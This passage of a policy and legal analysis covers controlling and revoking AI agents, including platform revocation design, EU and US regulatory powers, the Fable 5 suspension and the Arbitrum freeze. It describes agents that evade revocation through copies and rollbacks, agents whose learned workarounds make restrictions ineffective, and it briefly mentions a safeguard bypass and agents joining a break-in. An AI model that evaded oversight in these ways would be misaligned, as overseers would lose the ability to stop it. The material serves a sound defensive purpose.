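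Checking every action makes services depend on the server. If it fails, they must either refuse every agent, which can accidentally halt the whole platform, or let revoked agents through. Whoever runs the server also learns what every agent does and when. South and colleagues note a similar privacy concern about central logging in existing identity systems.

It makes sense to choose the method according to how much harm an action could do. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a strict version for consequential transactions, in which the system checks that the agent's authority is still current, reserves the amount against its limits, and issues a single-use credential. Without the reservation, two agents sharing a last $100 could both pass the check before either had spent it. An operator could use this method for payments and let agents search for flights with 15-minute credentials.

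Short-lived credentials also let the issuer remove an agent quietly by declining the next renewal. The agent's owner may mistake this for a technical fault. Kasselman and colleagues require a log of revocations and their causes, but they don't require anyone to tell the owner.

### Agents that are replaced, copied or rolled back

Some agents can edit their own code, start copies of themselves or return to an earlier version. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show how this can multiply authority even when every individual change looks acceptable. For example, an agent with permission to spend 100 units makes two copies of itself. A system that checks each copy separately lets each one spend 100, because neither exceeds the original limit, so together the copies can spend 200.

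Copies can also get around a revocation. A copy that was offline when somebody revoked its parent may return with a stored permission that still looks valid. An owner who restores last month's version of an agent may also restore budget that the agent has since spent. If a system activates a replacement before shutting out the old version, a crash between the two steps leaves both able to act.

Zhu and Wang's solution is to keep a ledger outside the agents' control and treat authority as a fixed stock. For a budget, the rule is:

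total already spent + total remaining to all active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose the agent spends 30 of its 100 units and then splits in two. In a single step, the ledger shuts out the original and activates the copies, which split the remaining 70 units into 40 and 30. The copy with 40 spends 10, and its owner then replaces it with the original code. Restoring the code does not restore the units already spent, so the restored agent gets at most the 30 that the copy had left. The total is still 100 units, with 40 spent and 60 remaining.

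Zhu and Wang give each version a list of identifiers for itself and all its ancestors, so that revocation reaches every descendant. When an overseer revokes an ancestor, the ledger permanently adds that ancestor's identifier to a list of revoked ones. A gatekeeper compares the two lists before every protected action and blocks the action if they overlap. Nobody has to find an offline copy to stop it, because it fails the next time it attempts a protected action. It can work again only under a new grant from an independent source.

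Zhu and Wang prove that, under ten assumptions, their rules conserve authority. Their prototype also gave the expected answer for 32 test decisions, each run through two software interfaces. This is decent evidence that software can follow the rules, but the tests weren't run on a live platform. The prototype doesn't check who is calling it or verify digital signatures. It also forbids two active versions from holding the same permission, so two copies couldn't both have a general right to make payments.

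The most demanding assumption is that every action that matters passes through a gatekeeper. A marketplace operator can put one in front of its own payments but not the email account on an owner's computer.

### When a restriction works but no longer stops anything

An overseer can revoke the right permission immediately and for every descendant, yet still fail to prevent the harm because the agents have found another way to cause it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) illustrates this with an imagined delivery company. Planning agents issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it while deliveries continue elsewhere.

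As the agents then improve, checkers save verified routes for later use, and repair agents learn to restore failed communication relays. Deliveries speed up, and everyday records show no violations. But the next time the supervisor closes a region, vehicles keep entering it because a checker sends a saved route to a dispatcher through a repaired relay. Each agent is still acting within its role. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer keeps vehicles out. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective."

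They also describe a version of the company that avoids the problem. Before withholding routes stops working, the supervisor sets up and tests a gate where vehicles leave. The gate accepts a dispatch only with a current authorization for that region. Checkers can keep their saved routes, but the routes are useless without the authorization.

Han and Boyle define what the supervisor needs to preserve. Let h be the system's history and current state, and let J be an intervention that the supervisor has authority to use. Risk(J) is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens within a set period, allowing for a stated range of ways the agents might adapt, make repairs or work together. Service(J) is the amount of useful work that continues. With a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u, the usable interventions are:

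F(h) = {J : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}

As the agents learn, single interventions may drop out of this set. The supervisor keeps control only if the set never becomes empty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor tolerates a 1 percent risk of a vehicle entering the closed region and wants at least 80 percent of other deliveries to continue:

| Intervention | Risk before learning | Risk after learning | Service | Usable after learning? |
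|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 30% | 95% | No, too risky |
| Use the gate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 88% | Yes |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | No, too little service |

Without the gate, the set is empty after learning. The supervisor would have to accept the risk or stop every delivery.

The agents first needed fresh routes to deliver, but they can now keep delivering with saved routes and repaired relays. The dispatch gate lasts longer because a vehicle still can't leave without dispatch authority, however well the agents plan. This is a good reason to place controls where an action takes effect, as Zhu and Wang do with their gatekeeper.

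A gate can also fail if an update lets dispatchers pass their authority to other agents, because one of those agents may find a way around it. A supervisor needs records to know whether the gate still works. Han and Boyle call an intervention effective if it is in the usable set given what has actually happened, and justified if it is in that set under every history that fits the records. If nobody logged a delegation, the gate may be effective, but the supervisor can't justify relying on it.

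Han and Boyle want supervisors to prepare for this before each update by keeping a record of what each restriction blocks, which assumptions it depends on, and which changes require a new test. If an update will weaken an existing control, the supervisor should test a replacement, carry over any restriction already in force, and only then retire the old control. Permission to speed up deliveries shouldn't include permission to weaken a control, because the people who gain from faster deliveries may not bear the risk.

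A repair agent treats a cut relay as a broken link, even if the supervisor cut it on purpose. Han and Boyle suggest letting repair agents propose fixes while a separate process that the agents can't modify decides which to deploy. They also suggest separating the right to restrict from the right to restore.

Han and Boyle offer a research agenda, with no experiments. They don't show how often agents outgrow a restriction, or how much service is lost when a gate is added. Their risk measure is also hard to use because it depends on a list of the ways agents might adapt, and the list may omit the dangerous one. They admit that adding a gate is easy once someone knows about the bypass, and that the difficulty is knowing about it in advance.

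Computer security has long required every request to pass through a checkpoint. Han and Boyle acknowledge this tradition but argue that a checkpoint works only while every path leads through it, and that agents that learn and delegate keep creating new paths. To test this, they propose starting several groups of agents from the same history, varying what each group remembers and how it delegates, and then placing the same restriction on every group. If the groups respond alike, a simple checkpoint may be enough.

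Platform operators can test their own controls without waiting for those results. They usually can't see when an owner changes an agent, so they would have to run tests on a schedule as well as after their own updates. The tests should check whether the prohibited action still happens, because a failed login shows only that one credential has stopped working.

### When part of the chain is somewhere else

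Suppose Ana's holiday agent runs on a platform in Australia and the payment agent runs on one in Brazil. The Australian operator revokes the holiday agent's access. Whether that stops the payment depends largely on the Brazilian platform.

Under the IETF approach that Kasselman and colleagues recommend, an agent moves to another platform by exchanging its token for a grant that the other platform's server accepts. That server then issues its own token. Sweeney notes that this preserves identity across the chain but does not limit what each agent may do. The Australian operator can refuse to issue further grants and send a revocation notice. If the Brazilian platform hasn't subscribed to these notices, the payment agent can continue until its local token expires.

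An operator therefore has the most influence before authority leaves its platform. It can accept only partners that agree to act on revocation notices within a stated time. It can also require that foreign tokens expire no later than the permission behind them, and keep final approval of large payments on its own servers.

Once the authority has passed to another platform, the operator has to ask that platform for help. A request to cancel Ana's link to the payment agent is easier to accept than a request to freeze the agent, because a freeze would also hurt Ben and the agent's other customers. The operator should identify the exact delegation and include evidence that the other platform can check. A digital signature can prove who sent the request, but it doesn't oblige a company in another country to comply.

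Regulators have a similar problem. A regulator can act against companies within its jurisdiction, such as a local platform, bank or model developer, but it may need a foreign regulator's cooperation to reach the rest of the chain. Han and Boyle leave open how restrictions on parts of a system could add up to control of the whole. To stop a single payment, the overseer may need to control only one step that the payment must go through, such as the bank that holds Ana's money. If the agents can pay from an account elsewhere, blocking the payment at that bank will not be enough.

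## What may regulators and platforms do to agents under current law?

Few current laws mention AI agents, so regulators rely on broader rules about product safety, exports and consumer protection. Platform operators rely mostly on their terms of service (the contract users accept when they join) and on their technical ability to lock an agent out.

### What terms of service let an operator do

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can shop from inside a customer's account. Amazon complained that the agent did this without identifying itself, so Amazon could not distinguish it from a human customer.

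Amazon sued in November 2025 under two hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart. The CFAA makes it unlawful to obtain information by deliberately accessing a computer without authorization. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises a precedent that helped Amazon, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords. A company that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is then acting without authorization. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before the court has fully decided a case.

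The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's holding that when a customer tells Comet to do something on Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court found the Californian claim unlikely to succeed for the same reasons and sent the case back to the lower court, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon could still win with better evidence. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says the issue has no direct precedent and ties the answer to the facts. Comet is a browser that runs on the customer's computer. An agent that logs in from its developer's servers looks more like Power Ventures, so an operator may still have a hacking claim against that developer.

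The ruling did not give Comet a right to enter Amazon. Amazon can still try to block the software, or close the accounts of customers who use it, as far as its contract with them allows. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* predicts that companies will rely more on terms of service and less on hacking law. This is a mixed result for people who use agents, because the contract binds the customer, and the penalty therefore falls on them instead of the company that designed the agent. A customer could lose an account because Comet failed to identify itself, which only Perplexity can fix.

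### The Warner bill

Operators can use the same power to keep out competitors. Amazon has an assistant of its own, Alexa, and therefore a commercial reason to prefer that customers not bring another one. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft law on 29 June 2026 that would limit operators' freedom to exclude agents. Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, proposed that users of any online platform with more than 50 million US customers could appoint an agent to act for them there "on the same terms as a user". The operator could revoke or refuse that agent's access if:

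- the agent's provider has not registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency;
- the agent repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity;
- the customer has withdrawn consent.

A separate clause would have operators set privacy and security standards that are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and would let them turn away agents that fall short. The operator would file the standards with the FTC, which would publish them. The operator would also report each refusal to the FTC and give the agent's provider a notice with reasons. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, during which the operator could keep the agent out. The 14 is in brackets in the draft, so the number is still open. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if it found the refusal arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the operator's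 own information.

The draft would also let an operator cap how often agents use the platform, but only if the caps are public and reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of giving access. An operator would violate the draft's rules if it redesigned the interface in a way that unreasonably shut out authorized agents, whether that was the intent or just a substantial effect.

I see two gaps in this protection. The duties to report, give reasons and allow an appeal apply to refusals under the security standards but not to those under the clause on repeated fraud, so an operator might choose that clause to avoid explaining itself. The notice also goes to the agent's provider, so a customer who uses another company's agent would depend on that company to pass it on. A separate problem is that the word "repeatedly" restricts the operator. An agent that commits a single enormous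 fraud doesn't clearly meet the test, and the operator would have to rely on its security standards to remove it.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill does not settle who pays when an authenticated agent acts outside its instructions. It also does not address agents that control the user's browser, as Comet does, because it was drafted on the assumption that agents will use a separate interface built for them. The bill and the Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore cover different ways of accessing a platform.

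Goodman (2026) sees the bill as following the European Union's Digital Markets Act, whose similar access duties have proven difficult to enforce against Apple and Meta (*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). She also cites *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court strongly signalled that the First Amendment protects platforms' choices about which content to carry. A duty to admit agents that post on a forum like Moltbook would probably be more open to a First Amendment objection than a duty to admit agents that make purchases.

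### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for hiring or credit scoring and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books holidays would not.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must separately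 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border uses.

Article 26 adds that a business using a high-risk system must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article addresses the operator of a platform where other people's agents meet. If a recruiter sends its agent to a job marketplace, the duties fall on the agent's developer and on the recruiter. The AI Act gives the marketplace no new power to stop agents, so it has to rely on its contract.

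Article 79 of the Act gives powers to each member state's market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products on sale. An authority with sufficient reason to think an AI system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to act, the authority can ban or restrict the system on its national market.

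Such a ban is provisional. The authority must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states, who have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified; otherwise, the Commission decides whether it may stand.

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from the developer. Under Article 92 it can test a model if the documents aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the most capable models. To run these tests, it can ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93 it can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic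 risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A recall under Article 93 could stop agents on many platforms at once, yet the text only requires it to be "necessary and appropriate". For measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission's tests must first have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall must still be proportionate under general EU law, but a developer would find it easier to challenge one in court if the Act had specified the threshold.

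Article 94 gives developers of these models the procedural rights that companies already have under Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product checks. Companies have the same rights when national authorities act under Article 79. In both cases, the authority must state its exact grounds, inform the company without delay and explain how to challenge the decision. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. A private person whose agent stops working because the Commission recalled a model gets no hearing under Article 94.

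The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and left the main enforcement powers on schedule:

| Part of the AI Act | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on the practices first prohibited (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Developers' duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; older models have until 2 August 2027 |
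| National action against risky systems (Article 79) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models and developers' rights (Articles 91 to 94) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for listed uses such as hiring | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) for AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

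National authorities can already use Article 79, but they have less to enforce with it until the duties for high-risk systems begin. At the start of October 2026, the Commission had held its powers for two months and was not publicly known to have used them to restrict or recall a model.

### How the EU limits emergency powers

EU law also restricts who may hold a power like this. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled it in 1958.

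*Meroni* set conditions on delegation that still apply. An institution can delegate only powers it has itself, and the body that receives them must take on the same duties, such as giving reasons and accepting review by a court. The institution can delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body that was not given it under the treaties.

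The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tested these limits in financial markets. In 2012 the EU gave this agency an emergency power to restrict short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom, then a member, argued that deciding whether a market is in danger involves exactly the discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The Court rejected the challenge in January 2014, in case C-270/12, because the law hedged the power with precise conditions:

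- There must be a threat to the orderly functioning or integrity of markets, or to the stability of the financial system, and it must have cross-border implications.
- National authorities must have done nothing about the threat, or not enough.
- ESMA must consider whether the measure would significantly address the threat, whether traders could exploit differences between national rules, and whether the harm to markets would be out of proportion to the benefit.
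- It must consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the whole financial system, and notify national authorities, normally at least 24 hours ahead.
- It must publish the measure and its reasons before the measure takes effect.
- It must review the measure at least every three months, and the measure expires unless ESMA renews it.

The Court found these conditions sufficient in combination. It did not hold that every emergency power needs a three-month limit, or that such a limit would be enough by itself.

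ESMA used the power in March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It lowered the threshold at which traders had to report short positions to their national regulator from 0.2 to 0.1 percent of a company's share capital. It renewed the measure every three months and let it lapse in March 2021. This was a fairly gentle use of the power, since traders could still sell short.

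*Meroni* would matter if the EU gave a separate agency or an outside council the power to freeze agents. A law that let such a body freeze "any agent it considers dangerous" would probably fail, while one modelled on ESMA's conditions would be much more likely to survive. The doctrine doesn't limit the Commission's own use of Article 93, because the AI Office, which carries out this work, is part of the Commission. Nor does it bind a private platform that appoints its own council, though the platform could copy ESMA's conditions.

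### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used an emergency power with far fewer visible conditions. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter three days later ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

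The Commerce Department's order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. Any agent that ran on Fable 5 lost its model, regardless of its platform or owner.

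The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal bases for the letter. The first is 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation that covers military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The second is 50 USC 4817(b)(1), a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

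The first basis fit the order poorly. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the order covered all foreign nationals, and the letter did not name any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

A deeper problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's code or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Commerce Department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules and stated that potential access to a technology is not a release. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote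 access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

The government can counter that access to a model starts to look more like a transfer of technology if enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability. A foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also, with effort, recover a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exclude that version. I find the reply persuasive about the existing rules, but less so about what a new law should cover.

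The facts were also in dispute. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as enabling a cyber weapon, and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large stake in the results. But the government had published no evidence that anyone could use to check either account, and according to Gizmodo, the letter didn't mention cybersecurity.

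The department lifted the order in stages, approving access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and withdrawing the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

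Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter wrongly flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so users still bore part of the burden after the order ended.

ESMA would have had to publish its reasons before acting, and its measure would have expired after three months unless renewed. The Commerce Department's letter became public only when Bloomberg published it, four days after the order. In an emergency, the EU could also have acted against a model without a prior hearing, but it would have had to state its exact grounds and hear the developer soon afterwards. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

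Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein likewise argues that if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

### The FTC and the states

The FTC has a broader but slower power over agents under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A platform that secretly altered its customers' agents to favour its own products could well meet that test. The FTC would usually have to investigate and then bring a case, so this power is more useful for punishing or correcting a company's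 conduct than for stopping an agent quickly.

The FTC's position on AI has shifted. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

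State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. That would have been too slow to help Hugging Face, where the intrusion lasted three days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes a similar approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the summer's incidents, the New York City Council held a hearing on 5 October with AI companies and recently departed employees, but a hearing doesn't give the city any power over an agent.

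### Voluntary monitoring in the United Kingdom

British regulators relied on persuasion when Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK in late 2026. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. In a joint letter to ministers dated 16 November, the four asked companies to engage with them early, meet the applicable rules before launch, and check later changes against those rules, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026).

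They also published a joint statement on the "agentic economy". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) summarises its main point as "your agent's decision is still your decision", meaning that a business that deploys an agent stays responsible for what the agent does. Meta's terms for Moltbook place that responsibility on users, but such a term can't cancel a company's own duties under consumer or data protection law.

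On 24 November the CMA confirmed that Meta had changed its consumer terms for Muse after discussions with the regulator. The ICO announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement as the product develops. The FCA stressed that its rules apply to what an agent does. For example, an assistant that explains household spending may need no authorisation, but after an update it might start recommending loans, which can count as credit broking and require authorisation.

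The monitoring arrangement should help the ICO notice such changes, but it gives the regulator no new power to stop Muse. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the ICO can already order a company to stop processing personal data. Even an urgent order must give the company at least 24 hours to comply, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Meta cooperated voluntarily, but the regulators could have compelled it to act.

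This approach is quick and avoids a factual dispute like the one over Fable 5. But outsiders can't easily tell what Meta promised to report or what would lead the ICO to intervene.

Businesses that connect an outside agent to their own services can settle some of this by contract. Legal 500 suggests that a retailer might let an agent check an order's status but require separate approval before it can request refunds. The contract should state who may suspend a feature, what conditions must be met to restore it, and what happens to actions already in progress, such as whether the customer still gets a refund that the agent had started processing.

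## Who should approve an override, and on what grounds?

A written approval procedure can stop one employee with administrator access from freezing a customer's agent over a hunch or a grudge. If a ticket marketplace suspects that a seller's agent is taking payments from stolen cards, for example, the procedure should specify who decides whether to intervene, what they need to know first, how far they may go and what happens afterwards.

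The operator should start with a list of specific grounds for an override, such as stolen credentials, fraud or an attack on the platform. A ground like "conduct harmful to the community" is too vague because it covers almost anything, including an agent that undercuts the operator's own prices. The operator can't foresee every danger, so it might add "other serious and imminent harm" as a ground, but require more votes to approve those overrides and make them expire sooner.

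How much evidence the approvers need depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, H the harm a freeze would then prevent, and C the harm it would do to an innocent owner. On average the freeze does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C/(C + H)

If a one-day freeze would cost an innocent seller $1,000 and could save cardholders $9,000, the threshold for freezing is only a 10 percent chance that the seller is guilty. If the operator instead wants to take $9,000 from the seller and give it to the cardholders, a mistake costs as much as a correct decision saves, so the threshold rises to 50 percent. It should be higher if the seller couldn't get the money back. The same body can therefore reasonably freeze money on evidence too weak to justify giving it away.

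The approvers should choose the mildest measure that would work. Here the operator could block card payments and let the agent keep answering customers. The block should expire after a day or two unless the approvers renew it, so that a forgotten block doesn't become permanent. A second body should later decide whether the block was justified, and anyone who sells competing tickets should take no part in either decision. Most of these limits also applied to ESMA's emergency power over short selling.

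### The Arbitrum freeze

Arbitrum One is a blockchain network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Holders of its ARB token govern it through a body called the Arbitrum DAO, where they vote directly or through delegates. They also elect a 12-member Security Council. In an emergency, nine of the 12 members can change the network's core software immediately, without a token-holder vote.

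The council used this power in April 2026 after a theft from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token backed by Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH). CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that on 18 April attackers obtained about 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. Kelp's bridge, the software that moves tokens between blockchains, accepted a fraudulent message from them. The bridge needed approval from only one verifier, so one compromised approval was enough. LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, blamed Kelp for this setting, and Kelp replied that it was LayerZero's default.

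The attackers deposited much of the rsETH with the lending service Aave and borrowed ether against it. An address linked to them held about 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum One. Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the council took it:

1. The council upgraded the inbox, a program on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum One. The new version could send a transaction in another address's name.
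2. It sent a transaction in the name of the attackers' address, moving the ETH to a holding address.
3. It restored the inbox's original code.

All the steps ran as one action, so either all of them took effect or none did. Arbitrum contributors wrote the code, and council members verified it before signing. The action took place at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April, according to the official announcement cited by CryptoPotato. The council's notice gives the date as 21 April, which it already was in UTC.

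The council called this a freeze, but it moved the ETH, overriding the attackers' control by acting as if it were them. This could confuse people watching the blockchain. CryptoPotato reports that just before the intervention, an outside observer, Onchain Labs, thought the attackers had burned 30,766 ETH, or sent it where nobody could recover it. That amount matches the council's transfer, which suggests that the transfer was what Onchain Labs had seen.

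Arbitrum disclosed the freeze on 21 April, after it was complete. The forum notice gave the amount, the holding address and the method. A separate announcement on X said that law enforcement had provided input on the attackers' identity. According to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026), council member Griff Green then said that nine of the 12 members had backed the freeze, the minimum needed. The notice did not include the evidence against the attackers, the test the council had applied, or any check of whether members had money at stake.

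### The objections and the replies

Robby Greenfield, a commenter on the Arbitrum forum, approved of the result but objected that no rule confined the power to recovering stolen funds, so nine people could impersonate an address again for some other purpose. Others asked when the council may act, whether it needs a request from the authorities, and how soon a vote must follow. A user on X wondered how anyone could still call the network decentralised.

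Green replied that members had spent "countless hours" debating the technical, practical, ethical and political sides of the decision. One supporter pointed out that everybody knew the council existed. Another argued that the council had kept its action narrow, since it froze the funds, restored the code and let the token holders decide whether to release the money. But the council itself chose how narrowly to act, and removing the new function afterwards is a weak safeguard because nine members can put it back.

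Speed is a better defence. Greenfield noted that Aave's own governance could not adjust its lending settings fast enough to contain the damage. He credited Arbitrum with freezing the funds within hours, though the freeze came about two days after the theft. Even so, a full vote would have taken weeks, and the attackers were unlikely to wait. The council needed a fast procedure, but that procedure could have included published grounds.

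It's also unclear what kind of emergency the council was authorised to handle. One delegate observed that the theft didn't involve any flaw in Arbitrum's own software. If such thefts count as emergencies, the council might have to explain why it acts on some and not others.

### What happened to the ETH

On 25 April, several companies affected by the theft asked the DAO to release the ETH to a joint recovery effort. In Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound's *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), they estimated the process would take 49 days: a week of discussion, a week for a preliminary vote, a three-day delay, a two-week binding vote and an 18-day wait before execution. Borrowers trapped on Aave would keep paying interest in the meantime.

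One council member, writing only as a delegate, opposed a second emergency action to speed this up. They argued that it would violate Arbitrum's constitution, because slow repayment is not a security emergency. They suggested that the joint recovery effort instead borrow ETH from a large holder and repay it once the frozen ETH was released. This was a sensible limit on emergency action, since the vote had been skipped because the money might disappear, and the freeze had removed that risk.

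Delegates disagreed about who should get the ETH. Some wanted Arbitrum's users repaid in full before anyone else because Arbitrum's council had secured it. Others answered that the ETH had never belonged to Arbitrum and should help all rsETH holders equally. The companies avoided choosing by promising that other contributions would cover the whole shortfall.

The companies planned to send the ETH to a shared wallet. Under the original plan, any two of three organisations could spend from it, but after feedback the companies announced that three of four would have to approve. A forum user objected that the wallet still required only two of three signatures, and that nobody could link its keys to the named organisations. The second complaint is serious even if the wallet did require three of four, because one person might hold several of the keys.

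Aave Labs also promised to pay the council members' legal costs and liabilities without a cap, including for gross negligence but not for fraud or wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since few people would serve on a council if one decision could bankrupt them. But this offer came from the party that gained from the freeze, and an owner whose assets the council froze by mistake would have no reason to make a similar one. A platform could remove this bias towards freezing by insuring its council in advance for either decision.

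On 1 May, lawyers for families who had won court judgments against North Korea, totaling about $877 million before interest, also claimed the ETH and served a restraining notice on the DAO. The lawyers attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group and argued that the country therefore had an interest in the ETH. Aave answered that a thief doesn't become the owner of what he steals.

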